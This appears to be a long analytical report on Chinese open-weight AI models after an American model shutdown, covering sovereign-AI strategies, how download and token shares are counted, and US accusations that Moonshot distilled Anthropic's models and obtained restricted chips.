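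European politicians also talked about an American "kill switch". Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. None of the politicians Nolan quotes proposed switching to Chinese models. Many looked instead to the French developer Mistral, although its models were behind the American ones.

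Europe's own plan was slow. On June 3, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package that would need an estimated €422 billion over a decade. It had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. According to The Decoder, European researchers disagreed about whether to attempt this, with some wanting huge joint investment and others thinking Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

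Businesses were more willing to use Chinese models. At the VivaTech fair in Paris the following week, Siemens said that it used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside American and European models. The carmaker Renault combined DeepSeek with models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens's digital industries business, told Reuters that flexibility was necessary. He thought that people often confuse sovereignty with economic self-sufficiency, which he considered the wrong aim. The French telecoms company Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home.

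These companies had adopted Chinese models before the shutdown, so it cannot have been their original reason for doing so. Cost was another reason to use several suppliers. Orange said its managers would be obsessed with the cost of a token for the rest of the year. According to an issue brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, a model's openness is near the top of what developers consider, along with how well it does the job.

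The shutdown gave Chinese developers a good sales argument. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and wrote that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment." Its shares rose by more than 30% in one day. In The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, described the episode as a "shot across the bow" that led companies to try open models. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled in June, though the new model and low prices probably contributed too.

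Other countries took the shutdown as a reason to build their own AI. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, now called AI a "strategic national asset." *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the shutdown revived an older debate in India and Europe about relying on foreign technology. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would replace one American supplier with another.

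### Chinese models in Singapore, Uganda, Abu Dhabi and Malaysia

AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, is one of the clearest examples of a public body building on Chinese weights. Its SEA-LION models are meant to handle Southeast Asian languages that most developers neglect, such as Burmese and Filipino. The programme built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, but chose Qwen for its latest, Xinhua reported. For that version, released in November 2025, it further trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on regional text.

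AI Singapore publishes the resulting weights, so each user decides who hosts the model and on whose chips. At 4 bits per weight, its 32 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, roughly a ninetieth of K3's size, and fit on a good laptop. When it came out, the model scored highest among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on the programme's own test of Southeast Asian languages. The result is evidence of the model's quality, but not of how many people use it. AI Singapore has changed its base model more than once, so if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the programme could use its training data and tests with another model.

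The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI faced a similar problem with far less money. Uganda has more than 40 languages, and the big developers support few of them well. In October 2025, Sunbird released two Sunflower models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, made by training Alibaba's Qwen 3 further on Ugandan languages. Sunbird reported that they understood most of these languages better than any other model. It also published the weights, so a clinic or a farm advice service could run Sunflower on rented or local machines. Alibaba would have had little commercial reason to do this work, and Sunbird could not have done it with a closed model unless the developer had offered fine-tuning and kept the result available.

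The United Arab Emirates used Chinese weights as a step towards training its own model. In September 2025, MBZUAI, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning that is unrelated to Kimi K2. They built it from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. The developers reported mathematics scores close to those of much larger models, although researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the comparison. For the next version, the university replaced Qwen with a base model it had trained itself, which few developing countries could afford to do.

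Malaysia is a weaker example than Chinese state media suggest. According to Xinhua, Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. A deputy minister did announce such a project that May, involving Huawei chips and a Malaysian company, Skyvast. But the deputy's office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Xinhua leaves this out and reports no results from the project. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement a year later, so the government was evidently not avoiding China, but it did not want to present a system of Chinese models and chips as national policy.

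Singapore, Uganda and the UAE were not among the 29 countries that signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on July 16. Their engineers could use Qwen without a diplomatic agreement. The two South-east Asian examples suggest that a technical team can adopt a Chinese model more easily than a government can endorse one.

Some Chinese AI that developing countries use does not give them this independence. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports that weather and disaster agencies in more than 40 countries had used the MAZU warning system through cloud platforms, and that Nigeria, Djibouti and Pakistan had customised versions. An agency that gets its warnings from a foreign cloud service could lose them overnight, much as Fable's users lost their model. At the July conference, China also introduced a "MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box". Its weather agency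 described this as a move from sharing finished products to providing the ability to make forecasts. The box could make users less dependent if they can operate it without Chinese help. The article's praise for MAZU comes from an official in Shanghai rather than from the countries using it.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and that DeepSeek had about half the market in Cuba and Belarus. A free chatbot is attractive where subscriptions are expensive or where American companies do not offer their services. But DeepSeek's app sends users' requests to DeepSeek's servers, so its adoption spreads Chinese technology without giving the users' countries any control over it.

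### Holding, hosting and building

The sovereignty argument runs together three abilities that have very different costs.

| Ability | What a country needs | What foreigners could still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | A download and a disk | New versions, and rented computers to run the model |
| Host the service | Chips, electricity and engineers | New versions and replacement chips |
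| Build a successor | A large cluster, training data and experienced researchers | More chips, and foreign research if others stop publishing it |

Almost any government can get a copy of K3's weights, but hosting the model takes at least a server full of the newest chips, and serving many users well takes far more. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites. Most of the remaining 10% is probably in rich countries.

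A government without enough chips can rent them, but if it runs K3 on an American cloud, Washington could order the cloud company to stop hosting it, and Beijing could do the same with a Chinese cloud. Open weights still help because the government could move the same model, with its own fine-tuning, to a host in a third country, which it could not have done with Fable. It would need to find that host and test the move in advance, since other affected users would be looking for spare chips at the same time.

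K3's licence creates another difficulty for countries that want a national service. A state telecoms company that sold ministries, schools and local businesses access to K3 would probably be large enough to need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Smaller Qwen models, such as those behind SEA-LION and Sunflower, have a much more permissive licence, which is one more reason they suit this purpose better than K3.

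Chips also come from abroad, mostly from American companies, with Huawei as the main Chinese alternative. Like a downloaded model, a chip already in a country's data centre keeps working if relations worsen, but the owner then has trouble with repairs and expansion. A country could therefore have enough hardware for this year's demand and still need a foreign government's permission to meet next year's.

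The same applies to the model. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only 14 weeks after K3. A government that could not get the new version could have kept using K3, but it would have been falling behind. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that translates tax forms into Luganda could be useful for years without an update, but one that helps a central bank look for weaknesses in its software would lose much of its value once attackers had a better model.

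Fine-tuning can keep an old model useful for longer, for instance by training it on new laws or another language, but it is much less likely to make K3 competitive with models released two years later. To compete with those, a country would have to train a successor, and K3's weights are only a partial guide because Moonshot did not release the training data. The UAE had the money to try. For most other countries, Lagodinsky's idea of sharing computing power with friendly countries looks more realistic than a national frontier model. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggested to Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller models that need less computing power, and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. That advice seems even better suited to countries with less money than Europe.

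### Whether adopters become dependent on China

Just before the Shanghai conference, the Economist column *America’s quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution* accepted that American behaviour gave other countries reason to worry, but warned against the Chinese alternative. It argued that openness is simply a sensible strategy for companies that are behind, because cheap downloadable models attract customers who would otherwise buy better American ones. The column also pointed to the political rules that Chinese models must follow and China's record of using its industrial strength to dominate others. It predicted that Chinese leaders would "choose control in an instant" if openness ever clashed with national security or the party's power.

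Global Times said The Economist was smearing China by calling its open AI a "trap". Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, told the newspaper that China was making it easier for poorer countries to start using AI by sharing cheap technology that others could copy, and was also helping them with training and governance. According to Lim and Wen, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV went further and accused the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain". It said China wanted to explore "another order" based on an open-source ecosystem.

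Song is right that the models have lowered the cost of starting, as the Ugandan case shows. But Song does not address The Economist's main question of what China would do if its interests changed, which good intentions today cannot settle, even if they are sincere.

Beijing's behaviour since then partly supports both sides. The October draft on export controls would give officials the kind of control The Economist predicted, but approval for publishing weights would be almost automatic. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. She thought a real cut-off might hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than it hurt the Chinese AI industry.

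A Chinese cut-off would still work differently from the American one in June. Fable's users lost access within hours to a model they were already using. If Beijing banned new releases, users of Qwen or K3 could keep using the models they had downloaded and take months or years to find a replacement. Many other developers would also have a reason to maintain tools for Alibaba's models, which had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Downloaded weights alone give China rather little power over their users.

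China would gain much more leverage over a country that not only downloaded its models but also ran them on a Chinese cloud, bought Huawei chips and relied on Chinese engineers. Beijing could then threaten to interrupt a service that people used every day.

Commentators in Singapore have been about equally wary of the United States and China. Jaipragas (2026) argued in *Open or closed AI?* that both countries had shown they were prepared to shut the rest of the world out of frontier models, and that smaller states should refuse to pick a side early. Zenobia Chan wrote in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that South-east Asia should care less about who builds the best model than about whether the technology is "locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible."

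Chinese open-weight models do well on the first of these tests because local groups can adapt them, but they do well on the second only where a local group can run them or switch hosts. Malaysia's quick retreat in 2025 suggests that the third test can be the hardest, at least when Huawei chips come with the model.

Officials have generally been less direct than the columnists. Modi's appeal to the G7 and Britain's request for an exemption suggest that governments still wanted the best American models after the shutdown. Malaysia's trade ministry distanced itself from a Chinese system without rejecting Chinese AI. Any position these governments share is probably close to that of ChapsVision, a French data analysis company, which said at VivaTech that sovereignty means having a reliable alternative when a critical service stops. A Chinese model on local machines can be that alternative for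 a country that mainly uses American AI, but not for one that already relies mainly on Chinese AI.

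## How much of the world's open-model use is Chinese

Chinese models now account for more than half of open language model downloads. They also handle more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, but receive a much smaller share of the money. Most of the downloads are of small models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, and K3 contributes very little to the totals.

### The 41% figure

The most frequently quoted figure, that Chinese models took 41% of downloads in a year, comes from a report Hugging Face (2026) published in March. daily.dev's summary of the report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Xinhua repeated the 41% in July. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, Hugging Face's chief executive had also been quoting it again.

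The report does not explain what the 41% is a share of. The Chinese and American shares leave 22.5% for everyone else, but the report attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent developers. These percentages can't all be shares of the same total unless the categories overlap. Hugging Face may have left out developers with no clear nationality, or credited copies and adaptations to the company that made the original model.

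How downloads are counted can change the result a lot. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count only one download per user per day. It also counted only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. More than half of downloads were of models from individuals and international or online groups. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than the official DeepSeek and Qwen accounts together.

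The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported different shares from the same study, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Its table gave Chinese models 2.7 billion downloads, but the study's data set, which goes back to 2020, contains only 2.2 billion in total. The table probably came from the study's public dashboard, which uses less precise data and does not remove repeated downloads. China led the United States by 8% in the study's figures and by 58% in The Decoder's.

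*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of only about 1,500 well-known language models, leaving out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. By its count, total downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion in March 2026, while those of American models grew from 177 million to 723 million and those of European models from 65 million to 163 million. Chinese models therefore had about 62% of the new downloads that year.

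Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so some of the growth in this series may come from the change of method. They say China overtook the United States in late July 2025, very close to that change, so the exact date is doubtful. The later gap of more than 400 million downloads is probably too large for the change to explain.

| Count | Period | What it includes | China | United States |
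|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024 – Aug 2025 | All kinds of model under a year old, one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | Popular new models, apparently with repeated downloads | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Feb 2025 – Feb 2026 | Not explained | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Mar 2025 – Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models, with repeated downloads | 62% | 32% |

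China leads on every count. The 41% figure falls between the highest and lowest estimates, and is hard to interpret without knowing the total.

More recent data suggest that the lead has grown. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), Qwen alone had 51% of language-model downloads on Hugging Face in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier and 7% in July 2024. Meta's share fell from 30% in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. The Stochastic Parrot is an AI-run news site, which is a reason for caution, but it used Hugging Face's public statistics and explained its method. It credited each copy or adaptation to the developer of the original model, which matters for Qwen because 38% of its September downloads were of versions that other accounts had uploaded.

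The 51% applies only to language models. Outside that category, an individual researcher's account, nreimers, had the most downloads in September, with 258 million. Google had 199 million and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had 168 million.

### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Its *Hub documentation* warns that the figures "are not deduplicated by user", so one user who fetches a model a hundred times adds a hundred downloads. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert calls the measure "very noisy" but "the best we have".

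Many of the repeated requests come from automated tests that programmers set up to run after every change to their software. If the software runs language models, a test may download one. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model that Meta released in 2022. Each test adds a download for an American company, although the model is only being used to check the software.

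Programmers prefer small models for such tests because they are quick to download. Small models also run on ordinary computers, which gives people reason to use them for real work too. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that declare their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. In Lambert and Brand's narrower group of language models, about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Alibaba publishes many small models, which gives it an advantage over Moonshot in download counts.

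Other problems make the counts too low. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other platforms, including Chinese ones such as ModelScope. The Chinese platform AtomGit has more than 11 million registered users, according to Xinhua, compared with Hugging Face's 13 million in 2025. Including Chinese platforms would almost certainly raise China's share, though much of the increase would come from users in China.

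Even the download totals are not completely stable. A user showed in a Hugging Face forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that the cumulative counts for some models had fallen from one day to the next. The site also sometimes records delayed downloads all at once, so a sudden jump doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more popular.

An invented example shows how far downloads and use can differ. Country A makes a tiny model that 1,000 software teams use in automated tests. Each team runs ten tests a day, and every test downloads the model and produces 1,000 tokens. Country B makes a huge model that 100 cloud companies download once each. Each company then produces a billion tokens a day for its customers. After 30 days, the results are:

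| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 300,000 | 100 |
| Share of downloads | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| Tokens produced | 300 million | 3 trillion |
| Share of tokens | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Counting one download per team per day would cut Country A's total to 30,000, but Country A would still have 99.7% of downloads. A closed model from a third country would not appear in the download figures, however many people used it.

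The real differences are less extreme. Lambert and Brand find that downloads broadly agree with the other evidence on use. The agreement is closer for countries than for companies. Qwen led downloads by a wide margin in early 2026, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models on OpenRouter.

### Models built on Chinese models

Derivative models are better evidence that developers chose a model deliberately, because someone has to adapt the original and publish the result. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, according to Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models and slightly more than Meta's and Google's combined. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 a day.

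The number of derivatives also depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model that mentioned Qwen in its tags. Many derivatives are only compressed copies that run on smaller computers. Lambert and Brand exclude most of these, along with any derivative that has five downloads or fewer. On their stricter count, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, almost all of it Qwen.

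South Korea is a useful check because it has its own AI developers and is an American ally. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face from January to August 2026, 49.3% were built on a Chinese model, 35.9% on an American one and 14.9% on a South Korean one. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. These figures come from the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, as reported by the Korean press and by Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. Qwen was the base for 864 of the models, about 95% of those built on a Chinese model.

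This count is good evidence that Chinese models have spread among developers abroad, because it covers people in one foreign country rather than downloads from anywhere. But it gives a student's weekend experiment the same weight as a model that a bank uses every day. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so many of these derivatives probably have few users.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

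OpenRouter measures use more directly, by counting the tokens that models process. In the week to November 22, 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. They ranked first for the 30th week in a row.

The national totals in these weekly reports seem to cover only the top-ranked models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week of October 5 to 11. OpenRouter handled 172 trillion that week, so 66 trillion are not attributed to either country. The five leading models, all Chinese, handled 81.8 trillion. If the Chinese total were complete, all other Chinese models together would have handled less than 5 trillion. The true shares of both countries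 are therefore probably higher.

CLSA, a Hong Kong brokerage, estimated the Chinese share of token use at about 65% in September, according to 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026). Weekly figures put the share at 48% for September 7 to 13, or 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*). CLSA's higher estimate makes sense if the weekly reports leave out less popular models.

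Much of the Chinese total comes from a few cheap models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the October week, almost a quarter of OpenRouter's total. Z.ai and Xiaomi ranked second and third, also with "Flash" models.

OpenRouter is not representative of the whole market, though. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited, and because they thought the figures favoured models without an API elsewhere. A large company that uses only Claude or GPT models can buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's ranking. Neither do those used by ChatGPT subscribers. OpenRouter's customers are more likely to be developers who compare models and prices, so the ranking probably overstates Chinese models' share of all AI use.

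Vercel, an American cloud platform for developers, also passes requests from its customers' applications to AI models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). That figure includes open models from every country, so Chinese open models handled at most 29%, well below their share on OpenRouter.

### Spending and company use

Chinese models handled about 65% of the tokens on OpenRouter in September, but CLSA estimated that they received only 30% of the spending. That works out to an average price per token about 77% lower than for other models, close to CLSA's own estimate of an 80% discount.

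The difference was larger on Vercel, where open models received less than 4% of spending in June. Tokens from closed models must have cost roughly ten times as much on average. 虎嗅网's summary presents the 4% as China's share of spending, but it covers all open models, so Chinese open models cannot have received more than that.

Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, pays about $700 a month for AI. Of that, $200 goes to Chinese models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which do about 90% of the tasks. The other $500 goes to Claude and ChatGPT, which Garcia trusts with the hardest planning and with checking the work. Chinese models therefore handle most of Garcia's tasks but account for less than a third of the spending.

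Spending is also an imperfect measure of importance. A cheap model that reads every customer's email may matter more to a business than an expensive one that an executive uses twice a week. Low prices also create demand. A company that would analyse only a small sample of documents at Anthropic's prices may analyse a million at DeepSeek's.

Not all spending on Chinese models goes to Chinese companies, since third-party hosts may keep the revenue from open models. MiniMax earns 73% of its revenue abroad but still makes heavy losses, according to 虎嗅网.

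Company surveys help explain the demand for cheap models, but they are little help in estimating the Chinese share. In June, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS reported that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending. One common method was "model routing", which sends simple requests to cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models. 龙 also reports that half of the 500 largest American companies use Hugging Face for their own private or open models. Companies can use model routing or Hugging Face without using Chinese models.

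### Claims of 3 billion and 10 billion downloads

In August, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compared this with Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. A day later, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face as well, but Rai cites an Alibaba statement, so it more likely came from the company.

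Alibaba's claim of three billion downloads in six months works out to 500 million a month. The Stochastic Parrot's figures imply about 450 million Qwen downloads in September, including downloads of other people's copies and adaptations. Alibaba's claim is possible if it used a similarly broad count or included other platforms. Its claim of more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's number from the same week, also suggests a broad count. Comparing a broad count with Google's 418 million would be misleading if Google's figure covered only downloads from its own accounts.

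The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, claimed on July 24 that Chinese open-weight language models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. Xinhua repeated the number without explaining which platforms it covered, when the count began, or how copies and repeated downloads were counted.

The People's Daily's figure of 10 billion downloads is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total of 1.15 billion, which ran to the beginning of March. Growth since then can't explain the difference, because it would have required about 1.8 billion downloads a month, roughly twice what The Stochastic Parrot's figures imply for language models from all countries in September. The People's Daily must have counted much more than Lambert and Brand did. Its total may be correct if it includes Chinese platforms, smaller models, other people's copies and every automated request. Even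 then, it wouldn't show how many people use the models, since it exceeds one download for every person on Earth.

### K3's own share

The main download totals quoted when K3 came out do not include it. Hugging Face's 41% figure covers a period that ended in February, Lambert and Brand's count ended in March, and the People's Daily published its figure of 10 billion three days before Moonshot released K3's weights.

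K3 has probably added little since then. Its model card gives no download count, but Moonshot AI's earlier K2.5 gives an idea of the scale. Released in January, K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by May 23, the fifth most among models with more than 250 billion parameters. Alibaba's most popular small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million, almost 18 times as many.

If K3 had received 11.7 million downloads in September alone, it would have accounted for little more than 1% of that month's language-model downloads. Its real share is probably smaller, because K3 needs much more hardware than K2.5.

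Lambert and Brand try to correct for size by comparing each model with others of similar size at the same age. Ninety days after its release, K2.5 had 9.55 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size group. But China's lead in downloads doesn't extend to models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads and the most popular Qwen had 4.4 million.

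Hosted use is a fairer measure of K3's popularity, since most of its users probably use it on someone else's servers. But K3 was not among the five most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of October 5 to 11. The fifth-placed model processed 8.28 trillion tokens, so K3 processed fewer than that, which is less than 5% of OpenRouter's total.

K3 may matter more than its share of tokens on OpenRouter suggests. It costs far more per token than the models at the top of the ranking, so its share of spending was probably larger. OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who use K3 through Moonshot's own apps or buy access directly from Amazon. Even so, China's lead on OpenRouter began more than two months before K3 launched and depended on much cheaper models, so K3 was not responsible for it.

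### Market share and influence

The national shares are based on where a model's developer is located, not where its users are. Hugging Face found that models typically get the most use in the region where they were made. Some of China's share therefore comes from Chinese users, and a rise in that share doesn't necessarily mean China has gained influence abroad. The South Korean figures are stronger evidence of such influence than the 41% share, though they come from a much smaller group.

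Influence over developers, including China's, can also disappear quickly because developers can easily switch models. Europe had 58% of new derivative models in January 2024, thanks to the French company Mistral, but only 4% two years later. Meta had 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August, although their data cover only the ten most popular open models each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within weeks of its release in December 2025.

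Qwen's position looks more secure than that of any single model on OpenRouter. Developers have written tools, guides and tests for it, and Hugging Face's August report describes it as "part of the default workflow" for people choosing a model to adapt. This gives Alibaba some influence over how others build AI, including which file formats they support and which model sizes they plan for.

These figures can't show whether using a Chinese model makes a country more dependent on China or more sympathetic to its government. A programme that adapts Qwen counts as one derivative whether it uses its own computers or relies on Alibaba's cloud and engineers.

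## The American accusations over distillation and chips, and the November 2026 chip rule

The American government accuses Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, and of using Nvidia chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. There is fairly good public evidence that Moonshot has trained models on Claude's outputs. The evidence that Fable in particular improved K3 much is weaker, and there is almost no public evidence for the chip accusation. But chips probably matter more for the future of China's open models, because a developer needs a large cluster to train a good model and doesn't need to copy Claude. Since November 19, a new American rule has made such clusters harder for Chinese companies to rent.

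### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer gives a strong model (the "teacher") a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. The developer discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the "student") to predict the remaining answers token by token. This works like ordinary training on internet text, except that the teacher wrote the text.

A student model learns much more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. If the teacher model outputs only "408" for 17 times 24, the student learns one fact. If the teacher writes out its working over 200 tokens, the student practises predicting 200 tokens and may learn a method that works for other numbers. American developers therefore hide much of their best models' reasoning from customers, and distillers try hard to get it.

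Distillation is also a normal part of building AI. The big laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to make small Qwen and Llama models much better at reasoning. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July 2026 with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, in which they called distillation essential and asked politicians not to confuse it with taking data without permission.

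Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale distillation without the model owner's consent. It does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. The law is less clear. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law has a usable definition of distillation, and that American companies had therefore chosen to lobby rather than sue. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards, which Anthropic says is common in these campaigns, is fraud regardless of how the courts treat distillation.

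### The accusations and the evidence

In a post on X on July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable with "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", Quartz reported. The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300-generation chips with an Nvidia processor, and American rules bar its sale to Chinese companies. Kratsios published no evidence for either accusation, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* pointed out.

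In early September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). CyberScoop reported that the agencies alleged Moonshot had distilled 18 American models for K2 and K3. They alleged that K2 had learned from GPT-4o, and that Moonshot had used "significant" amounts of Fable data in the later stages of training K3.

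Most of the public detail about how Moonshot did this comes from Anthropic. In February, it attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, partly because information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to TechInformed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses Moonshot of secretly passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and it kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

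Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. Moonshot did not respond to reporters on the day of Kratsios's post but has since denied the accusation. Still, Anthropic has given dates, methods and numbers of accounts, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models. All three companies gain from the accusation, but each has its own records, and it would be surprising if all three were wrong about the general pattern.

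The relaying also casts some doubt on tests of Kimi models that ran on Moonshot's own servers, since some of the answers might have come from Claude. Anthropic does not accuse Moonshot of cheating on tests in this way. Anyone can check K3's results by running the downloaded weights on another company's machines, which is one advantage of an open model over a closed one.

The Chinese government gave its first direct answer on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson called the accusations baseless and a double standard. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them, and that some already led the world. The ministry also said that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models. It named none, but Thinking Machines Lab's use of Kimi K2.5 to produce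 training data for Inkling is a public example. However, K2.5 was an open model whose licence permitted this, while Anthropic's terms did not permit what Moonshot allegedly did with Claude.

### Eighteen days with Fable

Fable was on sale from June 9 to 12 and, after the June shutdown, again from July 1, so it had been available for only about 18 days when K3 appeared on July 16.

This makes it practically impossible for Moonshot to have built K3 from Fable. In December 2025, half a year before Fable came out, the company told its staff that it would spend money on developing K3. The main stage of training, on trillions of tokens, takes months for a model of this size, and Moonshot must have finished most or all of it by July. It made decisions about K3's architecture even earlier.

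Moonshot could have used Fable in the final stage of training, when developers train a model on far fewer examples than in the main stage, choose good ones, and have the model practise tasks. The agencies allege that Moonshot used the Fable data in this stage. If Moonshot had sent requests to Fable at the rate Anthropic measured in the relaying case, about 30,000 a day, it would have collected 540,000 exchanges in 18 days. DeepSeek's experiment with small models needed only somewhat more. Moonshot would also have needed time to train on the exchanges and test the result, so the realistic number is lower, but not trivial.

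Distillers can also move fast. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to TechInformed. The Commerce Ministry's argument about the short interval therefore works well against the claim that Moonshot copied Fable wholesale, but not very well against the advisory's narrower claim.

Some evidence suggests Moonshot could access Fable. K3's model card records how often Fable handed tasks in one coding test to a weaker model, which Moonshot most likely learned by running the test itself. Running a benchmark is very different from harvesting training data, however. Anthropic said in its September report that the relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, its next model below Fable, but it also mentioned one distillation case that involved Fable.

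If Moonshot distilled Claude to build K3, it probably relied more on Opus and other older models than on Fable, because it would have had far more time to learn from them. But accusing Moonshot of distilling last winter's Opus would have been less dramatic in the week when K3 nearly caught up with Anthropic's best public model.

### How much distillation explains

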